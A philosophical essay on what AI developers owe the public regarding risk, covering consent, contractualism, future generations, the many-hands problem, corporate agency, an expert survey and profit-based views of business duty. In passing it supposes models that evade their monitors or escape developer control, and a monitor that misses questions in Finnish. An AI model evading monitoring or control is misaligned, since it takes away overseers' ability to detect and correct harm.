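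Maheshwari and Nyholm think that counting options misses what angered the residents of Chandler. Their account relies on the republican idea of freedom, on which a slave is unfree even if his master lets him do as he likes, because the master could change his mind at any time. One party dominates another when it can interfere with the other's choices at will and with impunity. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required them to consult residents. Whether residents could walk safely down the street therefore depended on decisions they could not influence.

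To avoid dominating people, a developer would have to give them some say in its decisions and a way to contest them, and it would have to answer to someone who could stop it to protect them. A company that answers to nobody still dominates the patient, however careful it is, much as a kind master still dominates his slave. A check that a company can decline, like the voluntary US review of frontier models, does little to limit its power. But even a regulator with full power to block releases could approve a reckless one. The patient would then be less dominated but no safer, so she also needs something like Kumar's limits on the risk itself.

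An obvious objection to the domination account is that it condemns too much, including throwing a frisbee in a park, which puts strangers at slight risk without their agreement. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination always counts against imposing a risk but can be outweighed by other considerations, such as the benefits of letting people play. This reply is sensible, but it weakens their claim elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. An AI developer could accept the account and still argue that benefits such as new medicines outweigh the domination.

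The account also fits children badly, because Maheshwari and Nyholm adopt Philip Pettit's theory of domination, which he meant to cover relations between adults. They accept that imposing risks on children may be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. There may be no single reason why imposing a risk is wrong.

### A veto for everyone

The simplest way to respect people would be to get their consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating, and the patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can be extended to require Altman to get agreement from each person whose life he puts at risk, though he at first finds the idea plausible. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto. Without a veto, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson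 thinks we should not call that informed consent.

Even if all but one person in a million agreed to a release, 8,000 people would still refuse. Requiring everyone's agreement would also have stopped railways and power stations. It would favour people who oppose a release, since a healthy person could veto a model but a dying patient who might benefit from it could not veto the delay. Supporters of this rule have to explain why imposing a risk on people requires their permission but leaving them in danger does not.

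Users can agree to some of the risks they take themselves, but not on behalf of other people, such as a patient on a ventilator. Even for their own risks, few users read the terms of service. For society as a whole, Häggström would replace individual consent with democratic consent, which raises the question of who may decide.

A developer that cannot ask everyone's permission can still meet part of the demand for consent by telling people about the risk. Telling them does not give them a veto, so Hansson's problem does not excuse secrecy. In March 2020, janitors at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had sent them to clean rooms used by people with Covid-19 without telling them. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she would not have gone to work had she known. A developer can publish what its tests found, although it may have to withhold details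 that would help an attacker until someone has fixed the flaw.

Hansson's own condition for an acceptable risk is that it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. Driving is the usual example, since most people endanger others a little and gain a lot from being able to travel. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination. A developer might meet Hansson's condition for a patient who needs a new drug, but would find it harder to meet for someone who loses her job to AI and gets little in return.

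### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, replaces actual consent with a test of what people could reasonably reject. An act is wrong if every principle that allows it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To apply the test, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest any one person has to the alternatives. We may not add up many people's small objections to outweigh one person's large objection.

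Whether we judge a risky act to be justified depends heavily on whether we compare people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a disease will leave each of a million children unable to use one leg. A vaccine prevents this, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child who takes it. Before anyone is vaccinated, every child has good reason to want the vaccine. Afterwards, we expect about one child to have died, and her loss is greater than the loss of a leg. If we compare the final outcomes one person at a time, her objection is the strongest and we have to withhold the vaccine.

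The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging policies before their outcomes are known. He argues that if a policy improves everyone's prospects, we can justify it to each of them, including those who turn out to be unlucky. Kumar takes a similar approach, in which the strength of an objection depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. This is a natural way to think about vaccines, and it would allow a developer to release a useful model that causes a few deaths, if the model improves the prospects of everyone it puts at risk.

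But judging before the fact can also permit a gamble with everyone's lives. Imagine that a release has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and gives one dying patient a 30 percent chance of a cure. Her objection to waiting is stronger than anyone else's objection to the release, because she would lose a 30 percent chance of survival and they would each face a 1 percent chance of death. Contractualists can't add up the objections of the other eight billion people, even though the release would cause 80 million deaths in expectation. They could reply that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be saved, but here it would have to be about 30 times stronger. If we judge after the fact, each victim of a catastrophe has lost as much as the patient would by dying.

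Both versions have problems. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging before the fact gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. In the vaccine case, if we knew in advance which child would die, her objection would become decisive, although there would still be one death. Suikkanen proposes judging by outcomes but counting the risks people had to live with among their burdens. *The Luckless and the Doomed* also defends judging after the fact, and looks for a reply to the charge that this would forbid many valuable activities. A developer is safest choosing a release that it could defend on either version, with a low risk for each person and no group that bears most of the danger.

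### People who do not exist yet

Kumar extends the argument to future generations with a case from Derek Parfit. A community buries nuclear waste in a place that will be safe for at least three centuries, which makes life somewhat better for the next hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people a disease. The disease has no symptoms until it kills them at about 40, and their lives are still worth living.

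The community seems to have wronged these people, but the non-identity problem, which is also a difficulty for the argument from large stakes, makes it hard to say how. None of the victims would have existed under the other energy policy, because very small changes can affect who is born. A man produces about 200 million sperm at a time, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which one fertilises the egg. If an act harms someone only when they would have been better off without it, the community's policy harmed none of the victims.

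Kumar answers that we never judge risks by exactly who the victims turn out to be. Suppose doctors warn a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. The couple ignores the advice and has a healthy child. Tests may later show that the child never carried a dangerous mutation, but her parents still put her at risk, given what they knew. A developer likewise owes something to future people, whoever they turn out to be. They have reason to want long lives and freedom from tyranny, and the developer must be able to justify its conduct to them.

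Parfit considered the reply that the victims would forgive the decision, since someone who is glad to be alive might waive any right that had to be violated for her to exist. Kumar grants that she may be unable to wish the decision undone, but he thinks she can still blame the people who made it, because they showed too little regard for whoever would come after them. This is a convincing criticism of those people, since they could not have known that the victims would forgive them. It is less clear that they wronged the victims, and a sceptic can accept that the decision was wrong without accepting that it wronged anyone in particular.

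Another answer is to change the definition of harm. As part of a broader view, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) defends the idea that an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before. This covers Parfit's victims, who are well until the disease strikes, but by itself it does not cover someone born into a lock-in, who was never better off.

Kumar cares about the difference because we usually treat duties to particular people as stricter than a general duty to make the world better. If developers owed future people only the general duty, the interests of customers and shareholders alive today might take priority.

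His argument covers lock-in much better than extinction. He says that if nobody who fits the description ever exists, the choice may have been wrong but it wronged no one. A developer whose model killed everybody would wrong the people it killed, but not the trillions who were then never born, who account for nearly all of the value in the longtermist's calculation.

The non-identity problem also applies to few people at first, and to more as new generations are born. A child who is five today will exist whether or not a company delays its next model, and she could spend seventy years under whatever regime AI helps to create. The ordinary objection to imposing a risk therefore applies to her in full.

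### The Paralysis Argument

If developers must not risk harming people, and every large decision has effects for centuries, they may be forbidden to do anything. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that this problem arises for anyone who believes both that doing harm is worse than allowing it and that avoiding harm matters more than providing an equal benefit.

The argument starts with a drive to the supermarket. Your trip slightly slows some cars and speeds up others, and this change in timing leads a couple to conceive a different child, who grows up to drive and has children who drive too. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred of these new motorists will be in a fatal crash. Over the centuries, your trip may cause thousands of deaths. It will probably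 prevent about as many, because other dangerous drivers will never be born.

Most people who believe in a strict duty not to harm would say that preventing some deaths does not make up for causing others. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you roll them, you get a dollar, and depending on the result, you either save a life or kill someone. You ought not to roll them. Driving to the supermarket looks like the same gamble on a much larger scale.

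We can write this as a sum. Suppose the trip causes N deaths and prevents N, that causing a death counts k times as much as preventing one, and that the groceries are worth g. The value of going is then

N − kN + g = g − (k − 1)N.

If you sit still at home, you merely allow whatever happens. The deaths and rescues you allow cancel out, so staying has a value of 0. With k = 2 and N = 1,000, you should go only if the groceries are worth more than 1,000 lives. For any k above 1, sitting still becomes the better choice once N is large enough.

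MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and take it as evidence that something is wrong with the usual duties not to harm. If the conclusion held, those duties would be useless for judging a developer, because they would forbid publishing a safety manual as well as releasing a model. Both actions change who is born.

One reply is that we may ignore effects that even a careful person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how likely an effect has to be before it counts. Suppose we may ignore any chance of harm below some fixed level, and the chance that pressing a button will kill one person is just below that level. If we then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, we clearly ought to reconsider pressing it, so the level cannot be the same for every harm. A developer could not dismiss a chance of catastrophe merely because the same chance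 of one death would be acceptable.

Another reply is that the later drivers, not you, cause the crashes. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that he will use them to murder civilians. The dealer is partly responsible for the harm even though someone else fires the guns. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that criminals will use its model to attack hospitals is partly responsible for those attacks.

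*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) offers a better reply: the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when an act raises somebody's risk of harm, judged before the fact. As far as anyone can tell, your drive is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so it raises nobody's risk. In the sum above, k then equals 1, the deaths caused and prevented cancel out, and you may drive to buy groceries. But rolling the enchanted dice still seems wrong, so if that also leaves each person's risk unchanged, Unruh's proposal seems to permit something wrong.

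MacAskill and Mogensen had already attacked a related reply with a case from Frances Kamm. A town buys an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian if that is the only way to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance lowers everyone's risk of death, yet buying it seems wrong. Frick has suggested that a machine standing in for a human driver must obey the moral rules that apply to the driver. But MacAskill and Mogensen find the purchase just as objectionable in a world where all vehicles drive themselves and the AI replaces nobody.

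"Raising somebody's risk" can mean two things, as the ambulance case shows. The ambulance makes townspeople more likely to be run over and killed by it, but less likely to die overall. If Unruh considers only overall risk, she has to accept the ambulance. If she counts each way of dying separately, the supermarket trip also raises the risk of being killed by a driver who would not otherwise have existed, and the paralysis returns. Overall risk seems the better choice, since it also explains why we may use a vaccine that occasionally kills, but then she needs another reason to reject the ambulance.

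MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. If you aim your actions at improving the very long-run future, you can weigh the unforeseen harm against the expected good of that future, rather than against a bag of groceries. They admit that this is extremely demanding, because it would justify only actions that serve that goal. It would also lead people who started from duties not to harm to much the same conclusion as the longtermists. People could accept Unruh's proposal while giving up much less of what they already believe.

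### AI risks that developers can foresee

On Unruh's view, the strict duty not to harm still applies to many risks from AI. The driver has no idea whether her trip to the shops will do more harm than good, but a developer whose tests show that a model can break into hospital systems has evidence that the model makes attacks more likely, even if it cannot say by how much. Häggström's point that nobody has a reliable probability for catastrophe therefore does not make a release comparable to the driver's trip.

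The same model may also help defenders. Suppose a hospital has a 2 percent chance of a serious attack each year. A general release adds 0.5 percentage points by helping criminals and removes 0.3 by improving defences, raising its patients' risk to 2.2 percent. If the company gives hospitals the model a few months early, they might fix enough flaws to lower the risk to 1.8 percent. But a hospital with no security staff might not benefit from early access, and its patients could still object to this plan.

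Similarly, some distant effects are predictable and others are not. Nobody can say whether releasing a chatbot in March instead of September will make life better in 2300, so a strict duty not to harm cannot determine the release date on the basis of such effects. But a company that sells a surveillance system to a dictator has good reason to expect oppression, even if it cannot know who the victims will be. The hardest case is AI development as a whole, because people disagree about whether it makes human extinction more or less likely. A developer that believes it makes extinction less likely could say that its work lowers everyone's risk. But if the developer also believes that another year of safety work would lower the risk further, it still has to explain to the people who would be safer if it waited why releasing the model now is justified.

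## The argument from developers' knowledge, control and profit

Many people think that a company such as OpenAI has a greater duty to manage AI's long-run risks than governments, chipmakers or banks do, because it creates the risks, knows the most about them, can reduce them most cheaply and makes money from them. A frontier developer often fits all four descriptions, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. Looking at people who fit only one can help.

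### Four reasons, one at a time

Suppose a hiker steps on a ledge that looks solid and sends a boulder onto the road below, just past a blind bend. She could not have expected it, gains nothing from it, and is no better able to warn drivers than the man walking behind her. If only one of them needs to run down to warn drivers, most people would say it should be her. So causing a danger adds some responsibility for dealing with it, even without fault, but not much, because the man would have to go if she twisted her ankle. It adds more when someone creates the danger knowingly, as a company does when it trains a model that it expects to be good at breaking into computers.

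Knowledge by itself supports a duty to disclose. An astronomer who alone has spotted an asteroid heading for Earth must check her figures and tell people, even though she did not cause the danger, cannot deflect the asteroid and will not profit from it. But nobody thinks she must build a rocket to stop it. An engineer who has left an AI company and knows about a flaw in its model would have the same duty to disclose. The philosopher Heather Douglas adds that experts should consider the consequences of being wrong. A scientist who tells a government that the risk of catastrophe is low needs to be surer than one whose mistake would do little harm. By that standard, a developer needs much better evidence to say that a model will not escape its control than to say that the model rarely makes spelling mistakes.

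Control alone can create a strict duty. In Peter Singer's example, a man walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He did not push her in, he has no special expertise and nobody will pay him, but he can save her and would only get his clothes muddy. Almost everyone agrees that he must save her. Fewer would say so if he would lose a leg, so control is a stronger reason for developers to take cheap precautions, such as fixing a known weakness, than to give up a year's revenue.

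The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law around a similar idea, that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose a weakness in a model helps criminals break into hospital computer systems. The company can fix it for $10 million, while 5,000 hospitals would each have to spend $100,000 on better defences, or $500 million altogether. The company should make the fix, even though the criminals are to blame for the attacks. But it doesn't follow from the saving alone that the company should pay for the fix, since each hospital could send it $2,000 to cover the work and still save $98,000. That conclusion also requires the premise that the company created the weakness or that it profits from the model.

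Profiting from AI does little on its own to create a duty to manage its risks. A hotel owner may fill her rooms because an AI company has built a data centre nearby, but she did not build it, does not understand it and could not stop it. If a model trained there later hurt people, we might hope that she would give to a relief fund, but we would not blame her for failing to prevent the harm. Profit matters more for a developer, because a company that keeps the gains from a risky product can hardly say that it cannot afford precautions and that strangers should bear the losses. A developer that still loses money is in much the same position, because its investors are betting on later gains.

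The hiker can say that she did not know about the danger, the astronomer that she could not prevent it, and the hotel owner that she had no say in it. A developer has none of these excuses if its own tests show that its model can break into hospitals' computer systems and it could fix this before selling the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it has still caused the risk but can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. It therefore has to meet most of its duty before publishing them.

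### Power and the duty to find out

Hans Jonas made power central to moral responsibility in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He thought older moral theories dealt mainly with people who lived near one another at the same time, because people could do little to affect anyone else. Technology now lets people affect the whole planet and distant generations, so he proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the lasting existence of genuinely human life.

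His model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn. The baby has made no bargain with its parents and can do nothing for them in return. The parents owe it care because they brought it into the world and it is completely in their power. People born under a lock-in would be just as powerless against the company that helped cause it.

Jonas also held that people have a duty to know as much about the effects of their actions as the scale of those effects requires, and to hold back where they cannot know enough. The duty to know matters because, if developers were responsible only for dangers they knew about, a company could escape its duties by cancelling its tests.

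Jonas would give a bad forecast more weight than a good one when the survival of humanity is at stake. This rule is of limited help in deciding whether to delay an AI system, because there can be bad forecasts about delay too, for instance that a pandemic will arrive before the system that could have stopped it.

The comparison with a baby is also awkward because parents make decisions for their children, while most of the public are adults who may not want a company to make decisions for them. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he saw some advantages in a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny.

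Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, face a related difficulty. They take five principles from the climate change debate for sharing out responsibility: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Effectiveness and ability both favour giving more responsibility to big companies and rich governments than to most citizens. But Persson and Hedlund also think that responsibility must come with matching influence, since it makes little sense to hold people responsible for something they have no say in. If developers were responsible for the whole future of AI, they would therefore have a claim to more power over it, which many people fear.

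A narrower duty avoids much of this problem. A company can stop its model from helping attackers without choosing the values that will govern the world. Persson and Hedlund add that ability can change. If fairness requires other people to share the responsibility, they need the means to do so. A developer could help by giving regulators and outside researchers enough access to its models to judge the risks for themselves.

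### Many hands

Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and it is often unclear what duties each of them has. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Suppose one engineer leaves some chemistry papers in the training data, another makes the model more willing to help, and a third builds a monitor that misses questions in Finnish. A manager who knows none of this sets the release date, and a user then gets the model to explain how to make a poison. Everyone at the company did their job reasonably well, but none of them controlled the result.

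In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Tricia Griffin, who studies the ethics of AI developers, discusses the child benefit scandal that brought down a Dutch government. An algorithm treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Somebody had set its parameters that way, but Griffin says the public debate never considered the developers.

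Having many colleagues can also make each person less careful. Suppose ten engineers review a model, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If they all relax because nine other people are looking, and each one's chance of noticing falls to 2 percent, the chance that all ten miss it rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. One engineer who became careful again would lower that to 0.8 × 0.98⁹, or about 67 percent. If the other nine were already careful, the same effort would lower the chance only from about 13 to 11 percent. Relying on colleagues to catch a flaw is therefore a worse excuse when more of them are doing the same.

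*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that we must either treat all the supposed gaps in responsibility for AI as cases of many hands, or stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that a group can itself be responsible.

### Whether a company can have duties

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure. He meant an organisation chart that sets out who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. When a board votes under those rules to release a model, the company may have its own reason, such as reaching customers before a rival, even if some directors voted for the release to get a bonus.

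In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit show that a company's judgment can even differ from that of every person in it. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a company will release a model only if it has fixed the known weaknesses, its monitoring works and the benefits are large enough. Each of its three directors thinks it has failed to meet a different one of these conditions.

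| | Weaknesses fixed? | Monitoring works? | Benefits large enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three directors think the company should withhold the model. But if its policy is to vote on each condition separately and release the model when all three pass, the model goes on sale, because each condition passes by two votes to one. A direct vote on the release would stop it, but the company would then have no reason to give for its decision, because it would have accepted that the model met every condition.

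List and Pettit hold that an agent can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. They think a well-organised company meets these conditions. Persson and Hedlund are more doubtful, because a company is not conscious and has no preferences of its own, but for practical purposes they treat companies as responsible.

It makes little difference to what the company should do. The company needs a rule that does not allow release when every director has a serious objection, and it needs staff to share what they know. The engineers in the poison example had enough information between them to foresee the danger, and a company that never has its engineers pool such information has a weak excuse for its ignorance. The company's responsibility does not replace that of its people. List and Pettit allow that those who designed the rule,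 those who let it stand and those who carried out the decision may each bear some responsibility.

### What is left for the engineer

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that the AI industry treats developers as central to its business but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* summarises four excuses that they found in studies of developers, along with their replies:

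- Developers say that they answer only for the uses they intended. But anyone who foresees a misuse should at least design against it.
- They say that nobody can predict how people will use a system. But developers choose and refine the data, so they are in the best position to anticipate misuse.
- They say that they were following orders. But they often have discretion over a model's parameters and thresholds.
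- They say that some harm, such as bias or lost jobs, is an inevitable part of progress. But if we know that harm is coming, we have more reason to prepare for it.

The reply about intentions is convincing. A social media feed can keep people reading, as its designers intended, and still leave them with such different pictures of the world that they can no longer argue sensibly with each other. The reply about ignorance works better for a system with one purpose than for a frontier model. Someone who builds a tool for sorting job applications can guess how it might be unfair, but nobody could list everything people will do with a model that writes code. As for orders, an engineer who sets the threshold for a safety monitor has real discretion, but she probably cannot move the release date. An employee whose visa depends on her job also has a better excuse than a famous researcher with offers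 from rival companies.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* reports interviews that Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans conducted with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, 13 of them in both years. The interviewees most often placed responsibility for social harms on the data. A salesman of AI customer service tools first said that people build "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody is accountable for the whole. Two years later, he said that a computer is only as biased as its data. Another interviewee objected that developers "can't blindly close our eyes" and blame what went into the system. This objection is the better argument, because people choose the data.

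The interviewees also tended to leave hard trade-offs to others. One man in a senior AI policy role said his side would point out the competing goals, let others choose between them, and not hold either choice against them. But another interviewee blocked a project the government had offered his company because he thought its aim, automating decisions about university scholarships, was a very bad idea. The interviewers found these people through LinkedIn events, so the study is better evidence of which excuses are common than of how staff at frontier developers now think.

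An engineer who objects has few good options. Griffin lists resigning, blowing the whistle and what she calls malicious compliance, which means doing the work badly or pretending that a request is technically impossible. An engineer who resigns may just be replaced by someone less careful. Malicious compliance is a dangerous habit in safety work, where colleagues have to trust one another's results. Whistleblowing can inform the public, as when Frances Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that Facebook's leaders knew about the harm its ranking systems did, but Griffin warns that it often ends the whistleblower's career. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives and ask developers to account for their own choices.

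Pope Leo XIV has urged people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* argues that individual virtue will not be enough. The poison example supports this view, since every engineer in it could have been conscientious. Engineers can do more together. The employees who signed the July 2026 open letter asked for something that none of them could have brought about alone, and none had to resign or sabotage anything to do so.

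### The view from 272 experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed account of where experts place responsibility. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

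Experts rated each risk's severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, huge financial losses, or a harm that is harder to count, such as worldwide authoritarian lock-in. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were.

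The experts also considered a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 percent. The centralisation of power was at 11 percent, as was inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks remained at 5 percent or more. The questionnaire did not describe the efforts, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

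The experts scored responsibility from 1 (none) to 5 (primary responsibility). Developers of general-purpose AI, like governments and standards bodies, had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while the public mostly had 2 or 3. On a similar scale for vulnerability, users and the public scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and developers typically scored 3 or 4. The experts rated firms that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable group and gave them comparatively low scores for responsibility, although some of these firms have earned enormous sums from AI. This suggests that the experts did not think profit alone creates much responsibility.

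Their comments mostly appeal to control. One expert held developers primarily responsible because they decide a model's design and default settings. Saeri and colleagues add that one safeguard in a model can reduce several risks at once, whereas users often act too late or on too small a scale. Another expert gave governments even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately a government's duty.

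Ratings like these can supply some of the facts for a moral argument. Experts know better than most people whether a hospital could defend itself against an AI-assisted attack, or whether a safeguard in the model would work. If they are right that developers can reduce a risk more cheaply than anyone else, that is a good reason to think developers should do it.

The scores are harder to interpret as judgments about duty. The survey defines responsibility in terms of capability, causal influence and obligation, but the experts gave a single score. Obligation is the duty itself, and the other two are possible grounds for it. An expert might give a developer a 5 because it could fix the problem, was making it worse or ought to take the lead, and the score would look the same. Saeri and colleagues recognise that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not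 settle them.

Agreement among experts also does not prove that a duty exists. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97 percent of doctors preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors knew a great deal about cancer, but they did not learn from that knowledge what they owed their patients.

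Only nine of the panel's members worked at frontier AI companies, while 102 worked at universities, so the result mostly shows outsiders assigning responsibility to developers. They may still be right, and they had less to lose than developers by saying that developers are responsible. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than other experts do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

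Saeri and colleagues fear that developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could fail together, because competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. A company that believes protecting the public is the government's job has a duty at least not to obstruct the government in doing it.

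## The view that a company owes profit within fair rules

The economist Milton Friedman also thought that protecting the public was the government's job, and he concluded that companies should not take it on. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that the only social responsibility of a business is to make as much money as it can within "the rules of the game", meaning open competition without deception or fraud. Much of the essay is about who has the right to spend whose money.

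### Other people's money

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company delays a model by six months, and this costs the shareholders $500 million. They hired her to earn them a return. If they had wanted to spend the money on safety, they could have collected their profits and donated them. Friedman would say that she has in effect taxed the shareholders and then decided how to spend the tax. She may also have taxed her customers, who wait longer for the product, and her staff, whose pay may suffer. Governments tax people too, but voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, whereas nobody elected the chief executive.

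The executive may also spend the money badly. Being good at making and selling a product gives her no special knowledge of whether holding down its price will reduce inflation or just cause shortages, or of how much shareholders should sacrifice to find out. An executive who wants to help people living in 2300 seems even worse placed to judge what will work and how much to spend on it.

Many people who worry about AI would reply that the danger is too urgent to wait for legislation. Friedman answers that such people have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically. This is his best argument, because anyone who fears that a few AI companies will choose humanity's future has some reason to prefer executives who only try to sell software.

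Friedman leaves more room for conscience than his reputation suggests. An executive may give away her own salary or resign, and a sole owner may spend his own profits on safety. Owners can set up a company for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and its managers should then pursue that purpose. Any company may spend money on safety if this pays in the long run. Friedman also requires managers to obey "ethical custom" as well as the law. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, objects that Friedman never explains or justifies this requirement. The requirement could matter a lot, because if custom forbids endangering strangers for money, many profitable AI releases would break the rules.

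Friedman's argument works better against corporate charity than against safety work. An executive who spends $10 million on malaria nets gives away her shareholders' money. If she spends it to stop her company's model from helping criminals break into hospitals, she is refusing to make $10 million by endangering patients, and it is not obvious that shareholders were ever entitled to that money. Friedman treats these cases alike, since his examples of spending other people's money include cutting pollution further than the law requires. His point about ignorance is also weaker for safety work, because a developer knows much more about its own model than about inflation. His objection that executives are unelected also applies to an executive's decision to put patients at risk.

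He could still say that dealing with the risk is up to legislators. Rauterberg, in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, considers it naive to think that managers have no duty where governments fail to act. Laws are expensive to enforce, officials cannot detect every wrong, and even responsive democracies often fail to pass laws that would do good.

Stakeholder theory, the leading view in business ethics, holds that managers should balance the interests of everyone the company affects, including workers, customers, suppliers and the wider society. In 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement supporting a similar view. But as Bennett points out, managers would still have to decide who counts as a stakeholder, what is good for each group and whose interests should give way. An AI executive could delay a model for the sake of society or release it early for the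 sake of patients, and claim to be following the theory either way. Experience with companies that have several goals is also discouraging. In the mid-twentieth century, many governments owned large firms that were supposed to both make money and serve the public. Rauterberg reports that these firms lost money, failed to deliver many of the social benefits and sometimes resisted regulation.

### What competition is for

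The philosopher Joseph Heath accepts that managers should usually pursue profit. In *Ethics for Capitalists*, Heath (2023) defends the market failures approach, which holds managers to pursuing profit in ways consistent with the purpose of markets, which is to produce and allocate goods efficiently.

Managers in the United States can go to prison for agreeing with competitors on prices, even though we usually admire cooperation. The law makes companies compete because competition benefits everybody else. Each firm tries to win customers with lower prices or better products, and resources go to what people are willing to pay for. Companies don't need to intend this benefit, just as two football teams can give the crowd a good match while thinking only about winning.

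Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, competition leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Among other things, buyers must know what they are buying, no firm can be powerful enough to set the market price, and there must be no externalities. When one of these conditions does not hold, there is a market failure, and a company may be able to profit at society's expense. For example, a factory can make more money by dumping its waste in a river. Heath concludes that managers must not create or exploit market failures, even when the law would let them, because doing so defeats the purpose of competition. Instead, they should act as if they were in a perfectly competitive market.

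On this view, an AI developer has some fairly specific duties. It should pay for precautions when they save strangers more than the precautions cost, whether or not a court would require it. If its tests show that a model sometimes evades its monitors, it should tell its customers, who cannot discover this for themselves. It should not ask for a safety rule if its main reason is that small competitors could not afford to follow it. It also should not lobby against rules that would make developers bear the cost of the risks they create.

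Heath leaves the fair distribution of wealth to the state, so he does not ask the developer to share its profits or make its models cheap for poor people. This is a large exemption if a few AI companies end up with much of the world's wealth.

### A release that pays the company and costs society

Suppose a company can earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model before its safety team has finished testing it. The early release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage to other people. The victims could sue, but the company can pay at most $100 billion. Its expected liability is therefore

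0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

and it expects to come out $100 million ahead. Society's expected loss is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

Even if we count the company's $200 million as a gain to society, the early release leaves society $800 million worse off in expectation. It could be worthwhile only if customers and others gained at least that much from having the model sooner.

The table shows what happens if the possible damage is smaller or larger, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance.

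| Possible damage | Company's expected liability | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million gain |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million gain |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $100 million | $800 million loss |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $100 million | $9.8 billion loss |

The company's expected liability stops growing above $100 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made this point in the magazine Noema, writing that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it might be. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, like those in the bottom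 rows.

Making the disaster less likely does not solve the problem either. With $1 trillion at stake, the early release is profitable for the company if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500, but it is worthwhile for society, leaving other benefits aside, only if the chance is below 1 in 5,000.

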